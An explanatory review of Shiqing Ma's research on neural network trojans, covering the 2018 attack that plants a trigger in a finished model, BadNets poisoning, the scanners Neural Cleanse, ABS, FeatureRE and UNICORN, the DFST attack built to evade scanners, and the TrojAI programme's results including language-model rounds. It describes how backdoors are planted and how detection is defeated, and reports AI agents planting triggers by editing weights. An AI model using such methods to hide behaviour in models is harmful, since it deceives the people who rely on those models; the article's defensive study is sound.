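# The influence of Shiqing Ma's trojan research on the study of neural network backdoors

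## The 2018 attack that hides a trojan in a finished model

A trojan, or backdoor, is behaviour that someone has deliberately hidden in a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. The trigger can be a sticker on a road sign, a burst of noise in a recording or a certain sequence of words. The wrong answer that the attacker wants the trigger to produce is called the target label. On inputs without the trigger, the network behaves as its users expect, so ordinary testing does not expose the trojan.

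Shiqing Ma, who studies the security of machine learning, is an associate professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst; he finished his doctorate at Purdue University in 2019 and taught at Rutgers until 2023, according to his UMass Amherst staff profile, *Shiqing Ma*. His first paper on trojans, *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, came out in 2018. Yingqi Liu was the first of its seven authors and Xiangyu Zhang the last. The attack is also a core part of Liu's dissertation, *Trojan Attacks and Defenses on Deep Neural Networks*, which Zhang supervised.

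A neural network passes its input through layers of small computing units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum to get its activation. For a whole layer, a = φ(w·p + b), where a holds the layer's activations, p the previous layer's activations, w the weights and b the constants, and φ is the non-linear function. In a network that sorts images, the last layer has one neuron per label, and the network's output is the label with the highest value. Training sets the weights, and a finished model is little more than a very long list of them. Nobody can tell by reading the list what the model will do with a given picture.

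### BadNets and data poisoning

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, planted trojans by data poisoning, adding doctored examples to the training data. Using photographs of American road signs, they pasted an image of a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note, onto copies of the stop signs. They labelled those copies as speed-limit signs and trained a sign detector on the mixture. The resulting networks classified more than 90% of the stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs, while their average accuracy on clean signs stayed within three percentage points of the 90.0% achieved by a network trained without the doctored examples. Gu and colleagues then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

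In this design, the attacker trains the model. The victim has either paid an outside firm to do the training or downloaded a maliciously trained network from a public collection. The danger of downloading a bad model was therefore already documented in 2017, and Liu, Ma and their co-authors did not introduce it.

### Tampering with someone else's model

Liu and colleagues' attacker starts with a finished model that someone else trained honestly and published. The attacker has the weights but not the training data. They considered this the realistic case because developers who share a model often withhold the data for privacy or copyright reasons. The attacker changes some of the weights and redistributes the altered copy.

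"Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks" illustrates the danger with a "conjectured scenario". A company publishes the network that steers its self-driving vehicle. An attacker downloads it, alters it so that the vehicle makes a U-turn whenever a special sign stands at the roadside, and republishes it. The vehicle drives normally when the sign is absent, and the two versions of the network differ only in their weights, which an inspector cannot interpret.

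The Liu and BadNets groups probably developed their attacks independently. Liu and colleagues first issued their work as a Purdue technical report in 2017, the same year as BadNets, and their conference paper does not cite BadNets. The forerunner they name is a 2013 article by Geigel, whose attack interfered with the training itself.

### How the attack works

The main test case was a public face recogniser with 38 layers and about 15 million neurons, which can identify 2,622 people. In the demonstration, the attacker wants it to identify anyone who carries the trigger as the actor A. J. Buckley.

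The attack begins by generating a trigger. The attacker chooses only its outline and position, for instance a small square or the shape of a company logo. The program then picks the neuron in a middle layer with the largest total weight on its connections to the previous layer, and adjusts only the pixels inside the outline until that neuron fires strongly. It does this by minimising (v − a(x))², where a(x) is the neuron's activation when the patch x is the network's input, and v is a high value set by the attacker. Each step shifts the pixels slightly in the direction that reduces the gap. In one run the activation rose from 0 to 107. The same procedure left a randomly picked neuron at 0, and the trojan built on that neuron worked on 47.4% of images stamped with the trigger, compared with 91.6% for the well-connected neuron.

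Liu and colleagues also tried a simpler approach, teaching the network to react to an arbitrary logo. They looked for neurons that responded to the logo and strengthened their links to the output. Accuracy on clean images fell to 65%, and the trigger worked only 64% of the time. An arbitrary picture tends to excite many neurons weakly and none strongly, so there is no good place to attach the new behaviour.

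The second phase uses the model itself to generate substitutes for the missing training data. The attacker needs examples that the network already classifies correctly, because retraining without them would ruin its normal performance. The program starts from an average of many faces in an unrelated public collection and adjusts the pixels until the network classifies the image as a given person with near certainty. It repeats this for every person the network can recognize. Most of the resulting images look nothing like the people they represent, but they work well enough for retraining if the program smooths out the speckle while generating them. Skipping that step lowered clean accuracy by 1.7 points.

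An earlier, failed version of the attack shows why the stand-ins matter. Liu and colleagues retrained the face network on stamped photographs of strangers, using a method that keeps changes to the weights small. The trigger worked on 99% of strangers but on only 36% of the people the network had originally learned to recognise, because what it had learned about their faces outweighed the trigger.

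In the last phase, the attacker retrains the model on two copies of each stand-in image, one unaltered with its correct label and one stamped with the trigger and labelled as the target. Only the layers after the chosen neuron change. The retraining strengthens the path from that neuron to the target label and weakens other paths to that label, so that the model does not mistake ordinary faces for the target.

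Liu and colleagues compared a patch computed to excite an inner neuron with one computed to excite the target's own output neuron. Both versions kept 78.0% accuracy on clean images, but the inner-neuron trigger succeeded on 100% of stamped original images and the output-neuron trigger on 18.7%. Part of their explanation is that no layers lie between the output neuron and the answer, which leaves nothing to retrain. They also argue that the pixels in a small patch influence the output neuron too weakly to excite it. That second reason fits their own results poorly, because the patch did drive the output neuron to 0.987, close to the maximum of 1. But the program computes the patch against an empty background, whereas a real photograph also contains a face, which presumably outweighs the patch's effect on the output neuron.

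### Results in five applications

Liu and colleagues attacked five networks. For four of them, they report accuracy on clean inputs and the attack success rate, which is the share of stamped inputs that produce the attacker's chosen output. "Original" inputs come from the model's own data set, and "outside" inputs come from elsewhere. In the face test, the outside inputs show people who were not in the network's training data.

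| Network | Accuracy on clean inputs, before and after | Success on stamped original inputs | Success on stamped outside inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 78.0%, then 75.4% | 95.5% | 100% |
| Speech recognition | 99%, then 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Age recognition | 55.8%, then 55.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Sentence attitude | 79.0%, then 75.5% | 90.8% | 88.6% |

The "before" figures are the higher number in each pair, although the paper's text mistakenly describes the lower one as the accuracy of the untouched model. The detailed face results list 75.4% as the score of the trojaned network, after a loss of 2.6 points, and a later experiment in the paper implies the same "before" figures for all four networks. For the face recogniser, the 95.5% success rate on known faces is more informative than the rate on strangers. Strangers have no correct name in the network, so the trigger has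 less to override.

The triggers varied with the type of input. A short hiss at the start of a recording made the speech network classify a spoken five as a seven. A trigger made the age network place a woman over 60 in the group from birth to two years. In the network that classifies text as positive or negative, a five-word sequence in a 64-word input made the result positive.

The fifth network steered a car in a simulator, and its trigger was a roadside billboard. After retraining, the network turned slightly to the right when the billboard appeared, which was enough to take the car off the track. With the wheel's position measured from −1 to 1, the squared steering error was 0.018 without the billboard, the same as before the attack, and 0.393 with it.

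Triggers that were harder to see worked less often. The summary of results describes the face trigger as 70% transparent, but in the detailed results a patch that transparent worked on only 36.2% of the original images stamped with it. A 30% transparent patch worked on 86.8% and an opaque one on 98.8%. The logo behind the 95.5% figure was probably 30% transparent, since the square patch tested alongside it has the same success rate as the 30% transparent patch. Anyone looking at the photograph would see the logo. A watermark spread thinly over the whole image worked on 59.1%, less often than the compact shapes.

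Liu and colleagues also ran two experiments on what could happen after the altered model goes back online. In the first, they added a public benchmark's data to the retraining and produced a trojaned version of VGG16, a well-known image classifier, that scored 2.7 points higher on that benchmark than the original. A user who picks models by their scores would prefer the tampered one. On the face network, the same method raised accuracy by 1.6 points but cut the attack's success rate to 67.2%. The second experiment imitated a user who adapts a downloaded model to a new task. They retrained the last two layers of the trojaned age network to recognise gender. The attacker could no longer choose the output, but the trigger still lowered accuracy: the network scored 76.2% on clean faces and 56.0% on faces stamped with the trigger, while an untampered network retrained the same way scored 76.7%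 and 74.8%.

### How long it takes

In the abstract, Liu and colleagues say that the attack takes "minutes to hours", compared with weeks or months for the original training. Their timings support this for four of the five networks. The sentence and driving networks took about an hour and three quarters each, and the speech and age networks about seven hours each. For the face recogniser, computing the trigger took 12.7 minutes and retraining took 218, but generating the stand-in images took 5,000 minutes, or about three and a half days. Liu and colleagues also write that the method can trojan a very complex model "within a single day", which is wrong for the face recogniser, the most complex model in the paper. Their conference slides correctly give "several days" for that network.

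The program took several days because it had to reconstruct 2,622 people, one for each label, and spent just under two minutes on each. But it ran on an ordinary laptop without a graphics processor. That is still very little computation compared with training such a network from scratch, so the correction gives defenders little reassurance.

### The proposed defence

Liu and colleagues suggested detecting such models by looking at how their wrong answers are distributed across labels. Retraining biases a network towards the target label, so its mistakes should favour that label. In their test, the clean face network's wrong answers were spread almost evenly over the labels, while the target label stood out among those of the trojaned network.

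As a defence, this was only a sketch. The researchers published the chart for one network, said that the others looked similar, and gave no threshold or rate of false alarms. They also didn't specify whether the inputs behind the chart included stamped ones. If they did, a defender would need the trigger, which defenders don't have. Feature squeezing, an existing defence against a different problem, did badly in their tests. It coarsens an image to destroy small malicious changes. When they cut the colour depth to a single bit, accuracy on clean faces fell to 30.4% while the trigger's success rate rose to 96.65%. Several of the same researchers returned to detection in 2019 with ABS, a scanner that looks directly for compromised neurons.

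### Why the threat outlasted the technique

Few later attackers needed this method. Data poisoning became the most common way to plant a trojan in the research literature, according to Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, the closing account of a US intelligence research programme. The report lists the 2018 paper among the field's foundational works. The attack is now cited mainly as the standard example of changing a trained model directly. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls this "model poisoning" and cites the attack as a case of it in its taxonomy, and *Everyone's a little bit racist* (2026) pairs it with BadNets in the same way. The method's appeal was probably limited because the attacker has to accept whatever odd-looking patch the program computes, and because the work grows with the number of labels. Models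 that write free text also have no short list of labels to reconstruct.

The attacker's position, starting from a finished model, remains much more relevant. Reese and colleagues explain that their programme concentrated on finished models because organisations often take them from vendors or open repositories and cannot see how they were trained. The company in the U-turn story is in the same situation. In 2023 Huynh and Hardouin, in *PoisonGPT*, demonstrated the risk with a language model. They edited the open model GPT-J-6B to give false information on one subject, then uploaded it to Hugging Face, a large public site for sharing models. They used neither a computed trigger nor stand-in data. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Plant Hidden Backdoors in Vision Models by Editing Weights Directly*, reported on work at Purdue and Stony Brook in which AI agents planted triggers in published models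 without any training data, with success rates of up to 100%.

Criminals use the same channel, so far with cruder tools. For *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. They contained ordinary malware and rigged chat templates (the text patterns that a program wraps around each prompt), but no behaviour hidden in the weights. In January 2026, Reese and colleagues also wrote that they knew of no hidden triggers in use outside research.

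## ABS, DFST and UNICORN: a scanner, an attack on it and a broader scanner

A scanner checks a finished model for a trojan using its weights and perhaps a few sample inputs, without access to the trigger. The defence suggested alongside the 2018 attack was to check whether a model's mistakes favour one label. When Wang, Yao and colleagues tried this in *Neural Cleanse* in 2019, it consistently missed the trojan in one of their networks, a traffic-sign classifier. They instead used trigger inversion, which searches by optimisation for an input change that acts as a trigger and treats an unusually effective one as evidence of a trojan.

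### Neural Cleanse and its weak points

To make a clean network label every picture "airplane", a program normally has to repaint a large part of each picture. If an attacker has trojaned the network with "airplane" as the target label, a small patch is enough. Neural Cleanse therefore takes each label in turn and computes the smallest patch that sends pictures of everything else to that label. The stamped picture is

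x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

where x is the original picture, Δ is a pattern of colours, and m is a mask that sets, pixel by pixel, how far the pattern covers the picture. The program adjusts m and Δ to minimise

ℓ(y, f(x′)) + λ|m|

The first term measures how far the network's output f(x′) is from the label y. The second penalizes large patches by adding up the mask's values, and λ sets the balance between the two. Once every label has a patch, the program divides each patch's distance from the median size by a measure of the typical distance. It flags any label whose patch is smaller than the median and scores above 2.

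Wang and colleagues tested six trojaned networks, two of them face recognisers from the 2018 attack. All six scored above 3, and their clean counterparts scored below 2. The patches recovered from the two face recognisers looked nothing like the planted ones and were far smaller, with mask totals of 311 and 574 against 3,481 and 3,598. These networks evidently reacted to a wider range of patterns than the attacker intended, so a scanner doesn't need to find the exact trigger.

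*ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) started from the weaknesses of Neural Cleanse. Yingqi Liu was again the first author and Xiangyu Zhang the last, with Ma fourth of six. They tested Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10, a public collection of small pictures in ten classes. With triggers covering 6% of the image, it detected about 67% of the trojaned models when it could use all 50,000 training pictures, and 20% when it had only ten, one per class. People who publish models often supply no more than one picture per class.

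The search can also find a real feature of the target class instead of the trigger. In one network with a yellow rectangle as the trigger and "airplane" as the target label, Neural Cleanse found something close to the rectangle in 60% of runs and a pattern that probably represented wings in the other 40%. A patch of wings also pushes the network's answer towards "airplane", but it is not unusually small, so Neural Cleanse does not flag it. Triggers without a fixed pixel pattern were even harder to detect. When the trigger was an Instagram filter, which changes each picture differently, Neural Cleanse detected between 17% and 33% of the models, even with the full training data.

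Liu and colleagues report that on one CIFAR-10 architecture, Neural Cleanse caught every trigger covering up to 4% of the image, 40% of those covering 6%, and none of the larger ones. This limit does not apply to all models. Wang and colleagues had detected triggers covering up to 18% of the image in a ten-digit classifier and 39% in a face recogniser with 1,283 labels. The limit depends on how large a patch is needed to make the model assign images to a clean label, and that size tends to grow with the number of labels.

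### How ABS scans a model

ABS stands for "artificial brain stimulation", after the medical technique of applying a current to part of a brain and watching the response. Liu and colleagues reasoned that if one trigger overrides the content of any picture, training has probably made some inner neuron respond to the trigger and push the answer to the target label.

ABS starts by running the network on one clean picture per label and recording every neuron's activation. It then takes one neuron, holds the rest of its layer at the recorded values, and runs the remaining layers repeatedly with different activations for that neuron. This produces a curve for each label showing how its output changes with the neuron's activation. The work of computing these curves exactly can grow exponentially with the number of layers, so ABS samples points and adds more wherever a curve bends.

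Next, ABS ranks the neurons. For each label, it measures how far a neuron can raise the output above its original value on each picture, and keeps the smallest increase. A neuron that raises the output on only some pictures therefore scores low. ABS then subtracts the second-largest label's increase from the largest label's. This filters out neurons that represent an ordinary feature shared by several classes, because they raise the output for more than one label. The ten highest-ranked neurons go on to the next stage.

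The paper illustrates this with a toy network that has two labels, "airplane" and "car". On an ordinary picture of an airplane, the neuron α has an activation of 20 and its neighbour β has 0. ABS holds β at 0 and varies α. The output for "car" stays low until α approaches 70, where it rises sharply in a narrow peak. Varying β produces no such peak. This makes α a suspect, but the experiment set its activation directly and doesn't show whether any actual picture could drive α to 70.

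The last stage of ABS computes a patch for each suspect neuron by minimising a loss. The loss falls as the chosen neuron's activation rises. It increases when other neurons in the layer move away from their normal values and when the patch gets bigger, with a steep extra penalty above a size limit, usually 6% of the picture. In a clean network the search tends to fail, because the same pixels influence many neurons and it is hard to move one without disturbing the others. A planted neuron is easier to move alone, because its trigger has to work on any picture. In the example, ABS finds a patch that takes α from 20 to 70 and raises the "car" output from 0.1 to 1.2. If the same patch makes the network classify other pictures as cars, ABS reports a trojan.

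For filters, ABS replaces the patch with a transformation of the whole picture, computed from each pixel and the largest, smallest and average values around it. Liu and colleagues restricted this to single-layer transformations, which cover the two Instagram filters they tested, and left more complex ones to later work.

### What the ABS tests measured

The test set contained 177 trojaned and 144 clean models, covering seven architectures and six data sets. Earlier defences had mostly been tested on fewer than ten models. For nearly every combination of model and trigger, the recovered triggers worked on 90% to 100% of the test images. The lowest figure, 77%, came from a BadNets sign detector whose trigger was a picture of a bomb. The corresponding figure for the clean version of that detector was only 5%.

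Those percentages are success rates of recovered triggers. In the comparison with Neural Cleanse, Liu and colleagues compared their average success rate with the share of trojaned models that Neural Cleanse had identified, and called both "detection accuracy", although the two numbers measure different things. Calculating a detection rate requires a cut-off score, and the paper gives raw scores because the final verdict depends on adjustable settings. The scores are also coarse, because ABS used 30% of the supplied pictures to build the trigger and tested it on the rest, only a handful for a ten-class model.

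The cut-off matters because some clean models scored high too. On CIFAR-10, the best "trigger" recovered from a clean model worked on 80% of images, only ten points below the weakest trojaned models. For one architecture, two of the 20 clean models reached that level and most of the others stayed below 65%. Liu and colleagues found that high-scoring patches resembled antlers and made the models classify pictures as deer. Most of the deer photographs in CIFAR-10 show antlers, and the networks had learned to rely on them. A weakness like this, which works much like a trigger but was not planted, is called a natural trojan. There is no obvious way for a scanner based on trigger inversion to distinguish it from a deliberate one. Liu and colleagues suggested checking whether the recovered pattern also appears in ordinary pictures of the target label, but did not build the check.

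The same ambiguity appeared when ABS scanned 30 models from a public collection, 15 that guess a person's age and 15 that guess gender. In one age model, a single patch sent 88.1% of test pictures to the 25–32 group, while no other age model exceeded 57%. ABS calls this model "fairly suspicious, or at least faulty", and the evidence supports little more than that. One gender model reached 85.9%, but several others scored nearly as high.

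ABS was also faster than Neural Cleanse. On the largest traffic-sign network, ABS took 26 minutes and Neural Cleanse took 14 hours. On a face recogniser with 2,622 labels, ABS took about five hours, and Neural Cleanse had not finished after 96 hours. Neural Cleanse repeats its search for every label, whereas the computation ABS needs grows mainly with the number of neurons.

Liu and colleagues state two assumptions that ABS depends on. The first is that the trigger works on any input, whatever its true label. When they tried ABS on a network whose triggers each affected only one class, it found nine of the ten triggers but also gave a clean model's deer label a score of 100%. The second assumption is that stimulating one neuron is enough to expose the trojan. To test it, they acted as an adaptive attacker, who knows how the scanner works, and trained models in three ways meant to spread the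 trojan over many neurons. ABS still detected these models, but had to examine 40 suspect neurons instead of ten. They warn that more advanced attacks could make ABS ineffective.

### DFST: a trigger with no fixed pixels

A year later, *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2020) described a more advanced attack, known as DFST. The paper appeared at a conference in 2021. Siyuan Cheng wrote it with Yingqi Liu, Ma and Zhang, who had all worked on ABS and so knew the scanner well.

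DFST uses a feature-space trigger, a property that the model extracts from the picture, so the changed pixels differ from image to image. In the experiments, the trigger was the look of a photograph taken at sunset. Adding it changes nearly every pixel, but the picture still shows the same thing. Networks without a backdoor classified between 55% and 88% of the altered pictures correctly, depending on the network, although their training data did not include the style.

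Cheng and colleagues noticed that even with a subtle trigger, such as a sunset style, a network may learn a shortcut, such as a purple tint, and ignore the rest of the style. A scanner can then recover a plain purple filter and flag the network. DFST therefore makes the network depend on deeper features, which many neurons represent jointly and no single neuron can reproduce. This undermines the second ABS assumption but not the first, since the sunset style still works on pictures of any class.

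The DFST paper tested nine trojaned models. Neural Cleanse flagged none of them, as their scores of 1.3 to 1.9 were below its threshold of 2. The trigger changes the whole picture, so the equivalent patch is large and does not stand out. ABS flagged five of the nine in an early version of the attack, when the networks could still rely on the shortcut, and none in the finished version. A third scanner, ULP, flagged none of the three models it could run on. ULP learns from examples to tell trojaned models from clean ones, and its examples included no DFST models. In six of the finished models, the trigger worked on 97.0% to 99.9% of images.

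Nine models is a small sample, and all of the scanners predate the attack. Still, ABS went from five detections to none when the sunset trigger stayed the same and only the features the network relied on changed. This is good evidence that the change in features caused the drop in detections.

### FeatureRE: searching inside the network

The first defence from Ma's own group at Rutgers was FeatureRE. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) based it on a regularity they had seen in several trojaned networks. (Zhenting Wang, the first author, is not the Bolun Wang who led Neural Cleanse.) Pictures carrying a trigger may differ in every pixel, but a certain group of activations deep inside the network takes nearly the same values for all of them. The other activations vary with the content of the picture and have little effect on the output.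 Geometrically, the triggered pictures lie close to a hyperplane, a flat surface in the space of activations.

FeatureRE searches jointly for a transformation of the picture and a mask that picks out the group of inner activations. The transformation is represented by a small neural network and can bend or recolour the whole image. The transformed picture must stay close to the original, the selected activations must barely vary across transformed pictures, and the mask must be small, about 5% of the activations by default. If the resulting activations produce the target label more than 80% of the time, FeatureRE reports a trojan. Unlike ABS, it does not require a single neuron to be responsible for the trojan.

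The paper reports an average detection accuracy of 93%, this time meaning the share of all models, clean and trojaned, that the scanner judged correctly. It also gives the accuracy of ABS on the same models. On CIFAR-10, with 20 trojaned and 20 clean models per attack, ABS scored 95% for patches, 83% for filters and 78% for WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the picture. For triggers that differ for each input, it scored 58%, where guessing would give 50%. The filter result is surprising because ABS was designed to handle simple filters, yet it missed seven of the 20 trojaned models.

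Wang and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker, who trains the network so that the trigger's activations no longer separate from the rest. This reduced FeatureRE's accuracy to 65%. It also lowered the network's accuracy on clean pictures to 87.4%, from 94.3% with an ordinary patch attack, and the attack success rate to 93.7%, from nearly 100%. The seven-point loss in accuracy might deter a user who compares models by their scores, but it would not alert someone who has no comparable clean model.

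### UNICORN: one formula for many kinds of trigger

A year later, four of the five FeatureRE researchers returned with a more general formulation. Neural Cleanse mixes a pattern into the pixels. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, keep the same mixing step but allow it to happen in some other representation of the picture:

x′ = φ⁻¹((1 − m)·φ(x) + m·t)

Here φ converts the picture from pixels into the other representation, m and t are the mask and pattern in that representation, and φ⁻¹ converts the result back. If φ leaves its input unchanged, the formula reduces to the one in Neural Cleanse. A filter or a warp has no fixed pattern in pixels, but it may have one after a suitable conversion. The defender does not know which conversion suits the attacker's trigger, so the scanner has to find φ along with m and t.

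UNICORN represents φ and its inverse by two neural networks and trains them during the search. With so much freedom, the program could easily invent a transformation that fools any network, clean or trojaned, so four constraints hold it back:

- Converting a picture and converting it back must return nearly the same picture.
- The mask may cover only about 10% of the new representation.
- The altered picture must look similar to the original.
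- The part of the inner activations that carries the trigger must produce the target label even when the program combines it with activations from other pictures.

The last constraint comes from the main idea of FeatureRE. Without this constraint, the average success rate of the recovered triggers on one architecture fell from 94% to about 65%.

The triggers UNICORN recovered worked on 95.60% of images on average, over eight attacks and nine architectures. The attacks included patches, blended images, three Instagram filters, warping and a reduction in the number of colours. As with ABS, this headline figure measures how well the recovered triggers work, not detection accuracy. It comes from trojaned models alone, so it does not measure how often a clean model would also yield a working "trigger".

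Wang and colleagues report detection accuracy separately, for three attacks on ResNet18 models trained on CIFAR-10. They flagged a model if the recovered trigger for any label worked on more than 90% of images. The FeatureRE tests used the same architecture, data set and numbers of models (20 clean and 20 trojaned for each attack), so the results are roughly comparable.

| Scanner | Where tested | Patch | Filter | Warping |
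|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | FeatureRE paper | 95% | 83% | 78% |
| FeatureRE | FeatureRE paper | 98% | 93% | 93% |
| Neural Cleanse | UNICORN paper | 95.0% | 52.5% | 67.5% |
| UNICORN | UNICORN paper | 95.0% | 97.5% | 92.5% |

Each model is worth 2.5 points, so FeatureRE and UNICORN differ by only one or two models, too few to show which is better. The *UNICORN* comparison includes neither FeatureRE nor ABS. The broader search brought no gain on patches, where K-arm, an earlier pixel-based scanner that Ma co-wrote with the Purdue group, got all 40 models right. It helped on filters and warping, where the pixel-based scanners did little better than chance or missed about half or more of the trojans.

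UNICORN is more general but slower, taking 2.7 times as long as Neural Cleanse. It also needs about ten clean pictures per class, whereas ABS needed only one. It handles only image models, and Wang and colleagues left language models to future work. UNICORN also requires the altered picture to look like the original, which assumes that the attacker keeps the trigger subtle. Liu and colleagues had argued in 2019 that a trigger need not be subtle, because nobody sees it until the attack begins.

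*UNICORN* reports no test against an adaptive attacker, and it cites DFST but does not include it among the eight attacks it tests. The main FeatureRE experiments also omit DFST, even though that paper uses it to explain why pixel-based scanners fail. Neither set of results shows whether the broader search would detect DFST, which had defeated ABS.

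## The TrojAI programme and the uptake in surveys and benchmarks

The researchers who built ABS, FeatureRE and UNICORN chose their own test models and knew which ones contained trojans. Teams in the TrojAI programme had neither advantage. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, paid several teams to build scanners, and NIST tested them. IARPA announced the programme in February 2019, began the work in 2020 and extended it in 2022. Reese and colleagues published the final report on 23 January 2026. Ma and Zhang belonged to a team that combined Purdue first with Rutgers and later with the University of Massachusetts.

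### Testing scanners on hidden models

For each round, the testers trained a batch of networks for one kind of task and planted trojans in about half of them. They released some of the models, with labels showing which had trojans, so that teams could develop their scanners, and kept two other sets hidden. They scored the scanners on the first hidden set and used the second, the holdout set, to check whether a team had tuned its scanner to the first.

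Each team packaged its scanner as a self-contained program, which it could upload at most about twice a day. NIST ran the program on a machine without internet access, and the program returned the probability that each model contained a trojan. NIST did not send out the test models because it wanted an automatic tool, and people might have inspected the models by hand.

The early rounds used cross-entropy as the main score. If the scanner assigns probability p that a model is trojaned, the loss is −ln p when the model is trojaned and −ln(1 − p) when it is clean. The score is the average loss, so lower is better. Answering 0.5 every time gives 0.693, and the pass mark was half of that, 0.3465.

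This rule penalizes confident mistakes. A scanner that classifies 90% of the models correctly scores 0.47 and fails if it always answers 0.99 or 0.01, but scores 0.33 and passes if it answers 0.9 or 0.1 instead. Teams soon learned to keep their probabilities away from 0 and 1, and the programme eventually made ROC-AUC its main measure. ROC-AUC is the chance that a scanner ranks a random trojaned model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so only the order of the answers matters. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. In August 2020 Indiana University's scanner had a ROC-AUC of 0.71, clearly better than guessing, but a cross-entropy of 6.19, about nine times the score for guessing.

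The first round, in 2020, used image classifiers. The organisers announced the holdout results in *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020). The team IceTorch led with a cross-entropy of 0.225 and a ROC-AUC of 0.97. Purdue and Rutgers competed under the name of the contractor Perspecta, which had a cross-entropy of 0.281.

Text classifiers followed in 2021, object detectors in 2022, and game-playing agents and malware detectors soon after. The first round on large language models came in April 2024. Across all rounds, the testers produced 19,264 models, the largest with nine billion parameters. They reduced the number of example models they released from 1,000 in the first round to 11 in a language-model round of October 2024, because a buyer checking a real model would rarely have hundreds of labelled models to learn from.

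### How the Purdue team scored

The final report gives trigger-inversion scores for teams from Purdue, Indiana and the research institute SRI. The table below compares their ROC-AUC scores with the best reported for weight analysis, the rival approach, in four of the rounds. A dash means the results tables list no score.

| Round | Purdue | SRI | Indiana | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, June 2020 | 0.91 | – | – | – |
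| Images, August 2020 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.71 | – |
| Images, December 2020 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.65 | – |
| Images, February 2021 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.61 | – |
| Text attitude, March 2021 | 0.94 | – | 0.95 | – |
| Text attitude, April 2021 | 0.94 | – | 0.79 | – |
| Names in text, May 2021 | 0.92 | – | 0.83 | – |
| Question answering, September 2021 | 0.92 | – | 0.84 | – |
| Mixed text tasks, January 2022 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
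| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | – | – | 0.96 |
| Images, September 2022 | – | 0.86 | – | 0.99 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.93 | – | – | 0.75 |
| Language models, April 2024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | – |

Purdue's results are the steadiest, between 0.90 and 0.96 in eleven rounds on images, text and object detection. However, IceTorch won the first round, and SRI ranked the models better than Purdue in February 2021, as did Indiana in March 2021. Purdue also has no trigger-inversion score for the rounds on game-playing agents and malware, where SRI scored between 0.99 and 1.00 in three rounds.

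Ma and Zhang are among the final report's authors, and their team wrote the pages about its own methods, so the praise of those methods is not independent. The scores are better evidence because they come from tests on NIST's hidden models. They still somewhat overstate every team's performance, because the leaderboard's results table, as NIST describes it, shows only each team's submission with the lowest cross-entropy, and a team could try many times. The score table also lists results by team, not by scanner, so it has no separate result for FeatureRE or UNICORN.

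The perfect score on language models came from a test of only 12 models. If six of them contained trojans, a scanner guessing at random would separate them perfectly from the clean ones once in 924 tries, so luck is unlikely to explain the score. But 12 models are too few to distinguish a good scanner from a nearly perfect one, and four teams scored 1.00. Purdue's entry, BAIT, tried to reconstruct the text that the attacker wanted the model to produce, rather than searching for a trigger. SRI looked for passages that the model had memorised unusually well. A later round had 136 test models, but the table of trigger-inversion scores has no entry for it.

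### Weight analysis as the rival approach

Weight analysis computes statistics of a suspect model's weights, such as their average, spread and extremes, without running the model. It feeds these to a classifier trained on models known to be clean or trojaned. The method is fast, and one such scanner took about ten minutes to process all the models in a malware round. It gives only a probability that the model is trojaned, whereas trigger inversion produces a trigger that an investigator can try out.

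A classifier trained on labelled models works better when the new models closely resemble its training models, as the two object-detection rounds show. In August 2022 a simple linear classifier matched Purdue's ROC-AUC of 0.96. In February 2023 the same method scored between 0.51 and 0.56, little better than guessing, and a more elaborate version reached 0.75, while Purdue scored 0.93. The Purdue team attributes the difference to the greater variety in the later round, which mixed several data sets and network designs, whereas the earlier round used one data set and two designs.

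Weight analysis also works better when all the suspect models derive from the same original, because a defender can subtract the original's weights and examine the difference. This applies to the 2018 attack, which alters a published model. If the untouched version is still available, comparing the two may be a better first step than searching for a trigger. Reese and colleagues nevertheless judge trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the competitive rounds, especially as the models grew.

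### How ABS had to change

ABS needed substantial changes to remain useful in these rounds. It was designed for triggers that work on any input, but a TrojAI trigger might affect only one class, for example by making the model classify one kind of traffic sign as another. The scanner then has to consider pairs of classes, which multiplies the computation.

K-Arm saves time by concentrating on the labels most likely to be a trojan's target. Like Neural Cleanse, it computes a patch for one label at a time, but after each short burst of optimisation it selects which label to work on next. It favours labels whose patches are already small or are shrinking quickly, because a planted trigger is usually easier to find than an accidental one. The selection is partly random, so labels whose patches shrink slowly at first can still be chosen later. In one TrojAI model, the patch for the true target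 label stayed larger than those for many other labels until the fifth burst, and then stood out as unusually small. The team reported that K-Arm cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with ABS and Neural Cleanse.

Ex-Ray deals with natural trojans, such as the antler patches in the ABS experiments. It runs after another scanner has found a suspicious trigger, and implements a version of the check that Liu and colleagues suggested.

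Suppose the trigger makes the network classify cats as dogs. Ex-Ray first finds the smallest set of inner neurons that distinguishes ordinary cats from ordinary dogs. Replacing the cats' activations at those neurons with the dogs' must make the network classify the cats as dogs, and vice versa. Ex-Ray then finds the corresponding set for cats with and without the trigger. If the two sets overlap heavily, the trigger probably resembles real dog features, and Ex-Ray dismisses it as natural. The Purdue team reports that this raised the accuracy of ABS by 17–41% and that of Neural Cleanse by 25%. It reduced false positives but didn't eliminate them, and Reese and colleagues describe them as a persistent problem throughout the programme.

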